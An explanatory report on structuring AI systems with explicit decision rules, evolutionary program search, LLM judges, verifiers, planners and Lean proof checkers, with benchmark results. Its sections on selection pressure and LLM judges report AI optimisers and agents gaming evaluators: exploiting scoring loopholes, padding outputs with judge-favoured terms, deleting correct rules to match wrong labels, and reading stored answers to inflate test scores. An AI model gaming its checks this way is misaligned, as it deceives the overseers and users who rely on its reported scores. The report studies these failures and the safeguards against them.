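The correction takes a lot of data when the threshold is so high, because distinguishing a true rate of 97% from one of 98% takes roughly a thousand checked cases. The shop also has to find out which customers were eligible, and it won't for those it refunds immediately unless it asks some of them for a receipt anyway. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. If 70% of customers are eligible, a model that reports 70% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish eligible customers from ineligible ones.

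### Three tests of an explicit decision layer

Sun compared explicit decision functions with prompted models on three tasks, mostly using Granite 4 Micro. In the first, a calendar task, the system had six turns to book a meeting from a request that might lack the date, start time, length or attendees, and a simulated user answered its questions. In the prompted version, one model call chose between asking and booking. In the explicit version, a model call estimated which details the user had given, and code applied three rules: ask if the last booking attempt failed, book if all four details are present, and otherwise ask for everything missing in one question. A third version retried after each failure, and with it Granite succeeded only when the request was complete from the start.

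| Details missing | Granite, prompted | Granite, explicit | Llama 3 8B, prompted | Llama 3 8B, explicit | Llama 3 8B, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 10 or 20 runs. When four details were missing, the prompted Granite model correctly began by asking in only one run out of ten. About half of its turns produced events that the system had to throw away.

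Llama scored 75% because of the fault Sun traced to the component that worded the questions. All of those failures came from requests that left out the meeting's length, where the success rate was 50%. Another fault remained after the repair. Given "Schedule a meeting with the usual team", the estimator counted "the usual team" as a named attendee, so the code tried to book. When the booking failed, the system asked the user to confirm, the user said yes, and the system still had no name. As in the 98% refund example, a sound rule acted on a bad estimate.

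In the second task, the system had to identify one of 200 fictional employees from a partial description. It could ask for another attribute, look at a candidate's full profile, or reject that candidate and try another. The explicit version divided 1 by the number of remaining candidates and generally looked at a profile once the result reached 0.4, which happened when two or fewer candidates remained. Sun ran each of five scenarios 20 times, and the explicit version always succeeded. The prompted model also succeeded every time in two scenarios, but its success rates in the other three were 85%, 95% and 35%. Adding advice about the policy to the prompt raised the 85% to 95% and the 95% to 100%, but did not change the 35%.

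That last scenario gives the largest gap and the weakest evidence. Looking at a wrong candidate also ruled out somebody else, and the code crossed that person off. Sun attributes the prompted model's failures to not having the shortened list when it needed it. The comparison therefore tests the effect of having code keep the list at least as much as the effect of having code make the decision. Sun also had to insert ten employees by hand, because the pattern rarely arose among randomly generated ones. The prompt's advice was also loose (clarifying first is "usually safer" with many candidates) and omitted the thresholds the code used.

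The third task was the retrieval test, with 150 questions in three groups of 50. The explicit version's large gain over the prompted one came on the middle group, whose answers lay within the nine passages the system was allowed to fetch. The system succeeded if the answer was among its passages when it stopped, so a rule that always fetched all nine would have scored 100% on that group without estimating anything. Using the model's estimate reduced fetching on easy questions, where the explicit version averaged 0.62 extra rounds and the rule would have used two.

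Sun also tested different sources for the estimate while keeping the stopping rule fixed. A blend of the model's judgment and embedding similarity did best, failing three times on the middle group. In all three failures, both estimates were too high because the passages were on the right topic and the model was overconfident that they contained the answer. Reweighting two estimates doesn't help when both are wrong, so Sun suggests adding a different kind of signal, such as requiring the model to quote the exact words that answer the question.

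Sun designed the tasks, the rules and the prompts the rules were compared with, and all eight scheduling requests are variations on one meeting. Tests like these can show that a mechanism works and that developers can use its logs to find the broken part, but they don't measure how much a business's own assistant would improve.

### Searching with a score

The same kind of score that code uses to pick from a short, prewritten list can also guide a search through candidates that nobody has listed. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (published in January 2024) and its successor AlphaEvolve (May 2025) use a language model to write programs and an automatic evaluator to choose among them.

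Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with a problem about networks. The goal is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. The traditional method starts from a random network, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score improves. FunSearch searches instead among programs that *generate* networks. It works in a loop:

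1. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a program and returns a number.
2. The system takes some of the best programs so far and has the language model write variations on them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each variation.
4. The best ones join the pool, and the loop starts again.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool. The system also keeps programs of different lengths and complexity so the pool doesn't converge on one approach.

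Searching among programs helps because many of the best mathematical objects are regular, and a few lines of code can describe them. But a language-model call takes much more time and compute than changing one line in a network, so AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that *search* for a good object. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. A single model call can then produce a program that quickly searches through millions of candidates.

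| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples used | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Larger language models | No benefit | Better results |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and beat it on several. On one of the easier problems, running a small model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published record, costing a few dollars. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per token. An evaluator that reliably discards bad suggestions makes a weak generator usable, although on a harder problem the small model never reached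 the most elaborate constructions.

The method has since spread beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a circuit now built into the company's AI chips and a 20% cut in redundant disk writes in its Spanner database. Google offered the system to cloud customers in a private preview (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and opened it to all of them in July 2026. One of the open versions, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

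Some of the newest results are in quantum computing. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate evaluator checked and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the search found circuits that needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation, than the best known designs. Many quantum programs are too large to test by running them on today's computers. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026), language-model agents instead prove each program's correctness and resource use in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The largest improvement was 290-fold, for quantum arithmetic.

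Much of the human work goes into writing the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but their mathematical problems had an obvious quantity to maximise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Even a correct score can guide the search poorly. On a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, the natural score is the number of touching pairs, which doesn't change as two cylinders move closer until they meet. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better because it reflected progress before they touched.

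### Why heavy selection finds the errors in a score

Any score that only approximates what its designer wants will overrate some candidates, and picking the top scorer favours them. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top scorer among ten candidates will score about 1.5 points too high, and the top scorer among a thousand about 3.2.

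Loopholes in a scoring function are worse than random error because they can inflate a score by much more. If one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug that awards a top score, somebody testing a single candidate will almost certainly miss it, but a search through 5,000 candidates has a more than 99% chance ($1-0.999^{5000}$) of finding at least one. The system then selects that candidate and uses it as a parent for the next round, so the loophole spreads.

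Georgiev and colleagues saw their system exploit flaws in its evaluators, which they call the "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator could check only a finite set of points, so a candidate could pass and still be negative between them. The system also exploited evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models. Nobody had told it to cheat, and the language model did not need to intend it, because selection favors candidates that exploit a loophole however they arise.

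Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems in the AlphaEvolve family in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* Some of the tasks came from programming contests, where the search used a public score but the organisers judged entries on private tests. The researchers re-scored the best programs from 30 cases on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving the public score in ways that did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

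A genuine rise in score can also mislead people about what the search has found. On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numerical constants, using a standard optimiser with 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the entire run. In one case, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program raised its score to 0.886. The later rounds had mostly been tuning constants, and doing so inefficiently. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were ones it had already deleted.

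Private tests are a good remedy as long as the search has no access to them. Once developers use the private score to choose between versions, it becomes part of the selection and begins to become less reliable in the same way.

### Language models as judges

No short program can measure whether a contract review is sound or an explanation is clear, so developers often have a second language model score the output. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such systems on contracts, compliance policies and code. One model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions. A judge model graded the results, and the system kept the instructions that scored best.

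The judge was consistently too generous. One program kept claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually have crashed. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. Another program had production passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error, but the judge praised its error handling as defensive. These mistakes are like estimating 98% in the refund formula when the true figure is far lower, and the optimiser could search for more of them.

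When a judge favoured certain key terms, the optimiser added a stock opening full of them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's accuracy at finding defects did not change. In another case, a faulty data import had marked some bad contracts as good, and the optimiser deleted the rules that correctly flagged missing tax clauses so that the system would agree with the wrong labels. On a contract test, agents with access to files looked up the stored answers and scored 47 out of 47. Without that access, the same instructions produced a score of 68.1%.

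In an early prototype, an optimiser meant to improve the judge's instructions replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the surrounding code couldn't read, so the code filled in a 3 for every grade. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

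Wahi first tried to improve the judge by rewriting its grading guide. Four rounds of clearer definitions, score caps and checking steps left its agreement with the reference grades no higher than at the start. Wahi then changed only the order of the output, so that the judge gave its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 23 of the 54 code collections (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), compared with 25 under the original guide. The average error was 0.57, down from 0.67 with the original guide. However, a model calibrated against human experts had produced the reference grades for 39 of the 54 collections.

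Wahi's broader answer was to take the final say away from the judge. If $S$ is the current set of instructions and $p$ a proposed change, the system applies $p$ only if

$$M(p)\wedge T(p)=1$$

Here $M(p)$ is 1 if the change passes a set of mechanical checks and $T(p)$ is 1 if a language-model reviewer approves it. The checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search the text for instructions to open files, and confirm that the output format still works. A mechanical rejection overrides the reviewer's approval, never the reverse. The reviewer can still veto a change that passes the checks, because only a language model can judge whether a new rule is sensible or merely memorises a test case. After applying the change, the system runs the tests again and keeps it only if

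$$R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S)$$

where $R$ is the measured pass rate and $S\oplus p$ the changed instructions.

These safeguards were triggered 13 times in about fifty rounds of optimisation. In six of those cases, a change had passed both the checks and the reviewer but then made results worse, once cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer reads a proposed change without seeing how it performs, so only retesting revealed the harm. Wahi also adds a test case that no system can pass without cheating, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a badly written test case that had exposed the agents copying stored answers.

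Retesting also uses far more tokens than the other steps. In one run with 100 cases, running the tests took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing faults, writing changes and reviewing them took about 15,000. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the optimiser could learn from and by 10.5 on the 19 it never saw, which suggests a real improvement. Wahi's other test sets were mostly too small for such a comparison, all the models came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run.

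Mechanical checks also make mistakes. Ordinary code gave an empty grading guide a score of 3, and another of Wahi's formulas failed correct quotations because they left out standard wording. The optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples at a time but the checks allowed only one, so the checks could reject work that followed the instructions exactly. Letting code make the final decision suits cases where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection. The kettle refund is one such case, because a wrong approval loses 40 points while a wrong rejection only means asking for a receipt.

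## What do verifiers and solvers add to a generator?

A scoring function ranks candidates, so one comes first even when all of them are bad. A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate and can reject them all, in which case the system tries again or reports that it found nothing. A solver does the search itself, so the model only has to state the problem. Verifiers and solvers can give guarantees that a language model alone cannot, but only for requirements that someone has written in a form a program can check.

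### The generate-and-test loop

Researchers at Arizona State University call their version of this design LLM-Modulo. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested it on four kinds of scheduling problem. The loop works like this:

1. Code builds a prompt from the problem, the required output format and a few worked examples.
2. The model returns a candidate plan.
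3. A format check confirms that code can read the plan. If it can't, the plan goes straight back to the model.
4. Further checks test the plan against each constraint, such as whether a flight exists between two cities on the route.
5. If any check fails, a controller combines the complaints into one message and sends it to the model with the original prompt and the rejected plan.
6. The loop ends when a plan passes every check, or after ten rounds without one.

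In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to plan a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for under $1,400. It booked a room whose minimum stay was too long and gave an invalid breakfast for the third day. The checks found both faults, and the next prompt listed them.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that violates the stated requirements. If all the checks are sound and together cover every requirement, any plan the system releases meets those requirements. This holds however the plan was generated, even at random.

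Soundness does not guarantee that the system releases any answers, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. A *complete* system finds a valid answer whenever one exists. This requires the generator to produce a valid answer within its budget and the verifier to accept it.

The benchmarks had both kinds of gap. The original code for grading calendar problems accepted only one reference answer, although some problems had several valid meeting times. Gundawar and colleagues rewrote it to accept them all. The meeting-planning tasks ask for a schedule that includes as many friends as possible, but the loop checked only whether each meeting was feasible. A schedule could pass even if it left out a friend the traveller had time to see.

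### What ten rounds achieved in 2024

The loop helped every model on every task. The middle column of this table gives the success rate GPT-4o would reach with ten independent tries at each problem, if each try had the same chance of success as its single attempt.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Ten independent tries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
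| Travel planning | 8.3% | 23.9% | 58% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 29% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 99.9% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | over 99.9% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

If each travel-planning try succeeds independently with probability 0.083, all ten fail with probability $(1-0.083)^{10}$, or about 0.42, so at least one succeeds 58% of the time. The loop succeeded less than half as often, for two reasons.

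First, the tries were not independent. Gundawar and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, and each new prompt contained the last failed plan, so each model tended to make similar mistakes again.

The second is that 8.3% is an average over easy and hard problems. Suppose the model has a one-in-three chance on a quarter of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 8.3%, but ten independent tries would solve only 24.6% of the problems, very close to what the loop achieved. The real spread of difficulty is unknown but certainly wide. On the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o solved none alone and six with the loop, while GPT-4o-mini solved none either way.

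Trip planning is the exception, since GPT-4o did better there than independent attempts would predict. Unlike blind retrying, feedback can guide the next attempt. On its own, GPT-4o also scored lower than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini (6.2%), so an easily corrected fault, such as bad formatting, may have lowered the score of its first attempts.

Several variations on the loop support this account. When GPT-4o-mini proposed several schedules at each step and all of them were followed up, its success rate on calendar problems rose from 61.6% to 87.4%, although this version also tested many more candidates. In another variation, code deleted unsuitable accommodation from later prompts so that the model could not pick it again, and GPT-4o's score on travel planning rose from 21.1% (slightly below the baseline in the main experiment) to 36.1%. Telling the model only that a time didn't work gave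 worse results than telling it why, but naming one specific problem helped about as much as listing them all.

The checks came from the benchmarks' grading code, so they were almost guaranteed to match the benchmarks' definition of success. A business would have to write its own checks. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write some, and after small repairs they worked as well as the originals. The planning models in the test are also two years old, and current models plan much better unaided.

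### When the verifier makes mistakes

Many useful verifiers are not sound. Software tests miss bugs, and a language model acting as reviewer misses more. Suppose a share $g$ of the generator's candidates are good, and the verifier accepts every good one but also a share $f$ of the bad ones. The chance that an accepted answer is good is then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{g}{g+f(1-g)}$$

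Take a verifier that wrongly accepts 5% of bad candidates, and give it 1,000 candidates to check.

| Good candidates | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 1 in 50 | 20 | 49 | 29% |

The verifier is the same in both rows, but its accepted answers are much less reliable in the second because many more of the candidates are bad. Developers are most likely to want a verifier for hard problems, where the generator is usually wrong and a 5% error rate is far too high. If one candidate in fifty is good, accepted answers are 99% reliable only if the verifier accepts no more than about one in 5,000 bad candidates. If it also rejects some good candidates, reliability falls further.

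Retrying can make this worse, because when the model cannot solve a problem at all, every round gives the verifier another wrong answer that it might accept. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance of releasing a wrong answer is 40% after ten rounds and 92% after fifty. With a sound verifier, the only downside of a bigger budget is the extra time and money.

A second verifier helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but adds nothing if both accept the same bad candidates. For example, if 2% of candidates are correct and a verifier accepts all of those plus 5% of the bad ones, 29% of the candidates it accepts are correct. Adding a second verifier with the same error rate but independent mistakes cuts the share of bad candidates accepted to 0.25%, and 89% of the candidates that pass both are correct.

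### Leaving the search to a solver

In the other design, the model only translates the problem into a formal language, and a conventional program solves it. Planning problems are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A *domain file* lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one needs and the changes it makes. A *problem file* lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal. The solver then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal.

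Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, explain why translating a problem is easier for a model than planning, using a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. With ten blocks, there are about 100 possible facts like "this block is on that one". Each can be true or false, so there are up to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) combinations, although most describe impossible arrangements. A model that writes the plan itself has to find a sequence of moves through the possible arrangements, while a model that translates the puzzle only has to write down the facts that hold at the start and at the end.

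The tests covered puzzles of 5 to 100 blocks. When three language models wrote the plans themselves, none solved more than 20% of the puzzles with 30 blocks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used as a translator, still scored 100% at 100 blocks. The older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks, then dropped to 30% at 100. Its most common mistakes were adding starting facts that the description did not contain (64% of the outputs analysed) and leaving out goals (57%). When code gave it one sentence at a time to translate, its score at 100 blocks rose to 100%.

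Unlike the generate-and-test loop, a solver with a complete search method is also guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, provided the formal problem is correct and there is enough time. The solver that Jiang and colleagues used could not finish the larger puzzles in time, so they scored the models by comparing each problem file with a correct one.

Most benchmark descriptions correspond almost line by line to the formal version, which makes translation look easier than it often is. "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is a short description, but its problem file is tens of thousands of lines long. On a sandwich-serving task with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash translated 80% of such descriptions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90%. With 1,000 children, neither could complete the files. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model write a short Python program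 that generates the problem file. The program stays about as long as the description, however large the problem gets. With this method, the best models made no errors on the new benchmark.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

Suppose the shop wants the cheapest way to get a replacement coffee machine to a customer by Friday. The model translates the deadline correctly into the formal problem but leaves out the instruction to minimise cost. The solver returns a plan to send the machine by private courier for $90. The plan meets the deadline, so a program that checks it only against the formal problem will find no error.

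In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had models write PDDL problem files from natural-language descriptions and checked each file in four ways. Code tested whether the file was readable and whether it fitted the domain. A solver looked for a plan, which a separate program validated. A language model compared the file with the description. Files that failed went back for up to two repairs. They then compared the results with correct reference files that the system had never seen.

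The table gives results for models given one worked example. Planetarium is a benchmark of classical puzzles for which code can test whether two files mean the same thing. The harder set adds durations, quantities and something to minimise or maximise.

| Model | Planetarium: valid plan found | Planetarium: same meaning as reference | Harder set: valid plan found | Harder set: exact match with reference |
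|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83% | 42% | 75% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, at least half of the Planetarium files that led to a valid plan described the wrong problem. With the stronger models, few did. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking what agents do, reports that over 96% of Planetarium files were syntactically correct but only 24.8% to 34.2% were semantically correct. Those figures are now badly out of date for the best models.

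An exact match, the measure in the last column, requires the same facts and the same objective, apart from the names of objects. A file can fail this test and still describe the task correctly, so some of the mismatches are harmless. Nobody has measured how many, but the typical faults included missing or wrong objectives and incomplete starting quantities, which would put the coffee machine in the $90 courier's van.

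The language model that reviewed the files was a poor safeguard. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. It had accepted 9 of the 17 faithful translations (53%) and 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones (43%). Faithful translations made up 71% of the sample and 75% of what the reviewer accepted, so its approval barely raised the chance that a translation was faithful. The sample is small and deliberately mixed different kinds of output, but the repair results also suggest that the reviewer was unreliable. On one group of puzzles, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's drafts that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after rounds of feedback.

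Everyday requests are also less tidy than benchmark descriptions, many of which are fairly formal or come from templates. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) used informal goals for testing video games. The models usually translated them correctly, and some of the failures came from ambiguity in the language. No translator can resolve a real ambiguity without asking. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, tools that ask the user to clarify reduce errors of meaning but don't eliminate them. Measuring the remaining errors requires a correct formal version for comparison, which doesn't exist for a new kind of task.

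### Proof checking

Formal mathematics is the strongest case for separating generation from checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is code that spells out every logical step. A relatively small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed rules, so a person or a model can write the proof and find it by any method.

The invariant subspace problem shows what this makes possible. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that every complex linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space has an eigenvector, a direction that it only rescales. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, meaning that the transformation maps it into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether something similar holds in infinite dimensions, namely whether every bounded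 linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space.

The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal Claude model, with a formal version in Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran three proof checkers, written in C++, Rust and Lean. All three accepted it. To confirm that the Rust checker could reject a proof, the auditors also ran it without permission to use one of the axioms the proof needs, and it rejected the proof. The theorem contradicts two 2023 preprints, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, which had each claimed that the answer was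 yes.

### When the checker itself has a bug

A proof checker is sound only if its code is correct. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a bug that Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, had in July 2026. Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and the kernel accepted it. The disproof was worthless because it exploited a missing check that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a formal report of the bug.

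The same file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, even though running a second checker should have caught the problem. Nanoda performed the check that the kernel lacked, but it had a different bug, and the file happened to trigger both. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code.

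The calculation with two 5% verifiers assumed that their errors are unrelated. That assumption fails if the verifiers share copied code. It also fails if the generator searches for something both verifiers will accept, because it can look for the rare candidates that both wrongly accept. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the worry that AI agents will do this as still theoretical, because he had only seen agents try to exploit bugs in Lean when people told them to.

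The developers responded by proving the checker correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision, and a proof that it is consistent. Everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a falsehood unless set theory is inconsistent. That rules out programming mistakes in the checking code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a Rust version, con-ron, and a tool to prove that it follows the same algorithm. Compiler bugs could now let a false proof through only if they made both versions accept it.

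Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Even so, an undetected false proof is much less likely than it was in July. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

### Is it the right theorem?

A kernel checks whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement is what the author meant to prove, because it receives only the statement and the proof. A program that compared the formal statement with an English one would have to interpret English, which would bring back the translation errors found in planning.

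Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since $0^3+0^3=0^3$, the formal statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

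This mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the files covered the main results, but a reader who saw the attached code could easily assume they did.

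Someone could also create such a mismatch on purpose. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two relied on an extra axiom or an unfinished step, which a command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed. Another skipped the kernel and failed when the proof was rechecked. But three files had altered the definitions behind familiar symbols, and these passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel, so only a person reading the definitions would notice the change.

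People did check the formal statement of the invariant subspace problem. The most important distinction was between a Hilbert space, which has a notion of angle as well as length, and the more general Banach space. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces in the 1980s, so if the formal statement had been about Banach spaces, the kernels would have accepted a proof of this old result. Go Check Yourself traced each term back to its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors also deleted "closed" from the condition on subspaces, which makes the theorem false, and the proof then failed.

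That audit was manageable because the statement is short and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have reviewed. Other statements are far harder to check. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. Most accidental errors would have made the statement false and therefore unprovable, but the proof cannot rule out an error that left the statement true and easier than the one intended.

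## Do the strongest models still need outside structure?

Many of the experiments with checking loops and solvers used language models that planned badly on their own. If a model can find valid plans unaided, a designer has less reason to add a solver, and perhaps less reason to add other components. Planning is a good test case because researchers argued for several years that language models could not plan at all.

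### The claim that language models cannot plan

"LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks" (2024) comes from the Arizona State University group behind LLM-Modulo, the generate-and-test loop. It argues that a language model writes text resembling the plans in its training data, without working out how each action changes the situation. If so, its plans should fail when a problem is long or unfamiliar. Strong evidence for this came from replacing every meaningful name in a puzzle with a random string. Early models then failed almost completely, although the logic of the puzzle was unchanged. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels.

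By early 2025 the models had improved but still trailed well behind classical planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, solved all but two. The models did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, and badly at a task in which a robot bartender must clean each glass before filling it. They might have seen these old problems in training, so even their successes are doubtful evidence that they can plan.

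### A test against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp designed a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, so no model could have memorised the answers. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in an older benchmark. Each model received the problem in PDDL, the formal planning language, along with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. With tools, a model could have written and run a search program, and the test would have measured a hybrid system.

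VAL, a separate validation program, checked every plan, and a task counted as solved only if its plan passed. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and gave each planner 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
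| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Gemini led by only 11 tasks, and another set of 360 tasks might reverse that, but even a tie would have been impossible two years earlier. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

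Random names still hurt the models' performance, so the meaning of words does help them. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the grid and the pushing rules. It recognised puzzles this way in four of the eight domains, so it may have been recalling known strategies. But it lost seven tasks in total across those four domains and seven across the other four, so recall explains little of its score.

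### What the classical planners still do better

The totals hide large differences between domains. This table compares the strongest Google and OpenAI models in the test with the best of the three planners in each domain. Scores are out of 45 tasks.

| Domain | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift control (Miconic) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Planetary rovers (Rovers) | 34 | 16 | 14 |
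| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Deliveries (Transport) | 33 | 30 | 27 |
| Painting floor tiles (Floortile) | 21 | 25 | 10 |
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 29 | 34 | 21 |
| Making sandwiches (Childsnack) | 31 | 44 | 38 |
| Collecting spanners (Spanner) | 38 | 45 | 45 |

The language models did best on plans that repeat the same pattern of actions many times, such as making sandwiches. Planners clearly outperformed them on the rover tasks, where several vehicles have to divide sampling, photography and data transmission among themselves.

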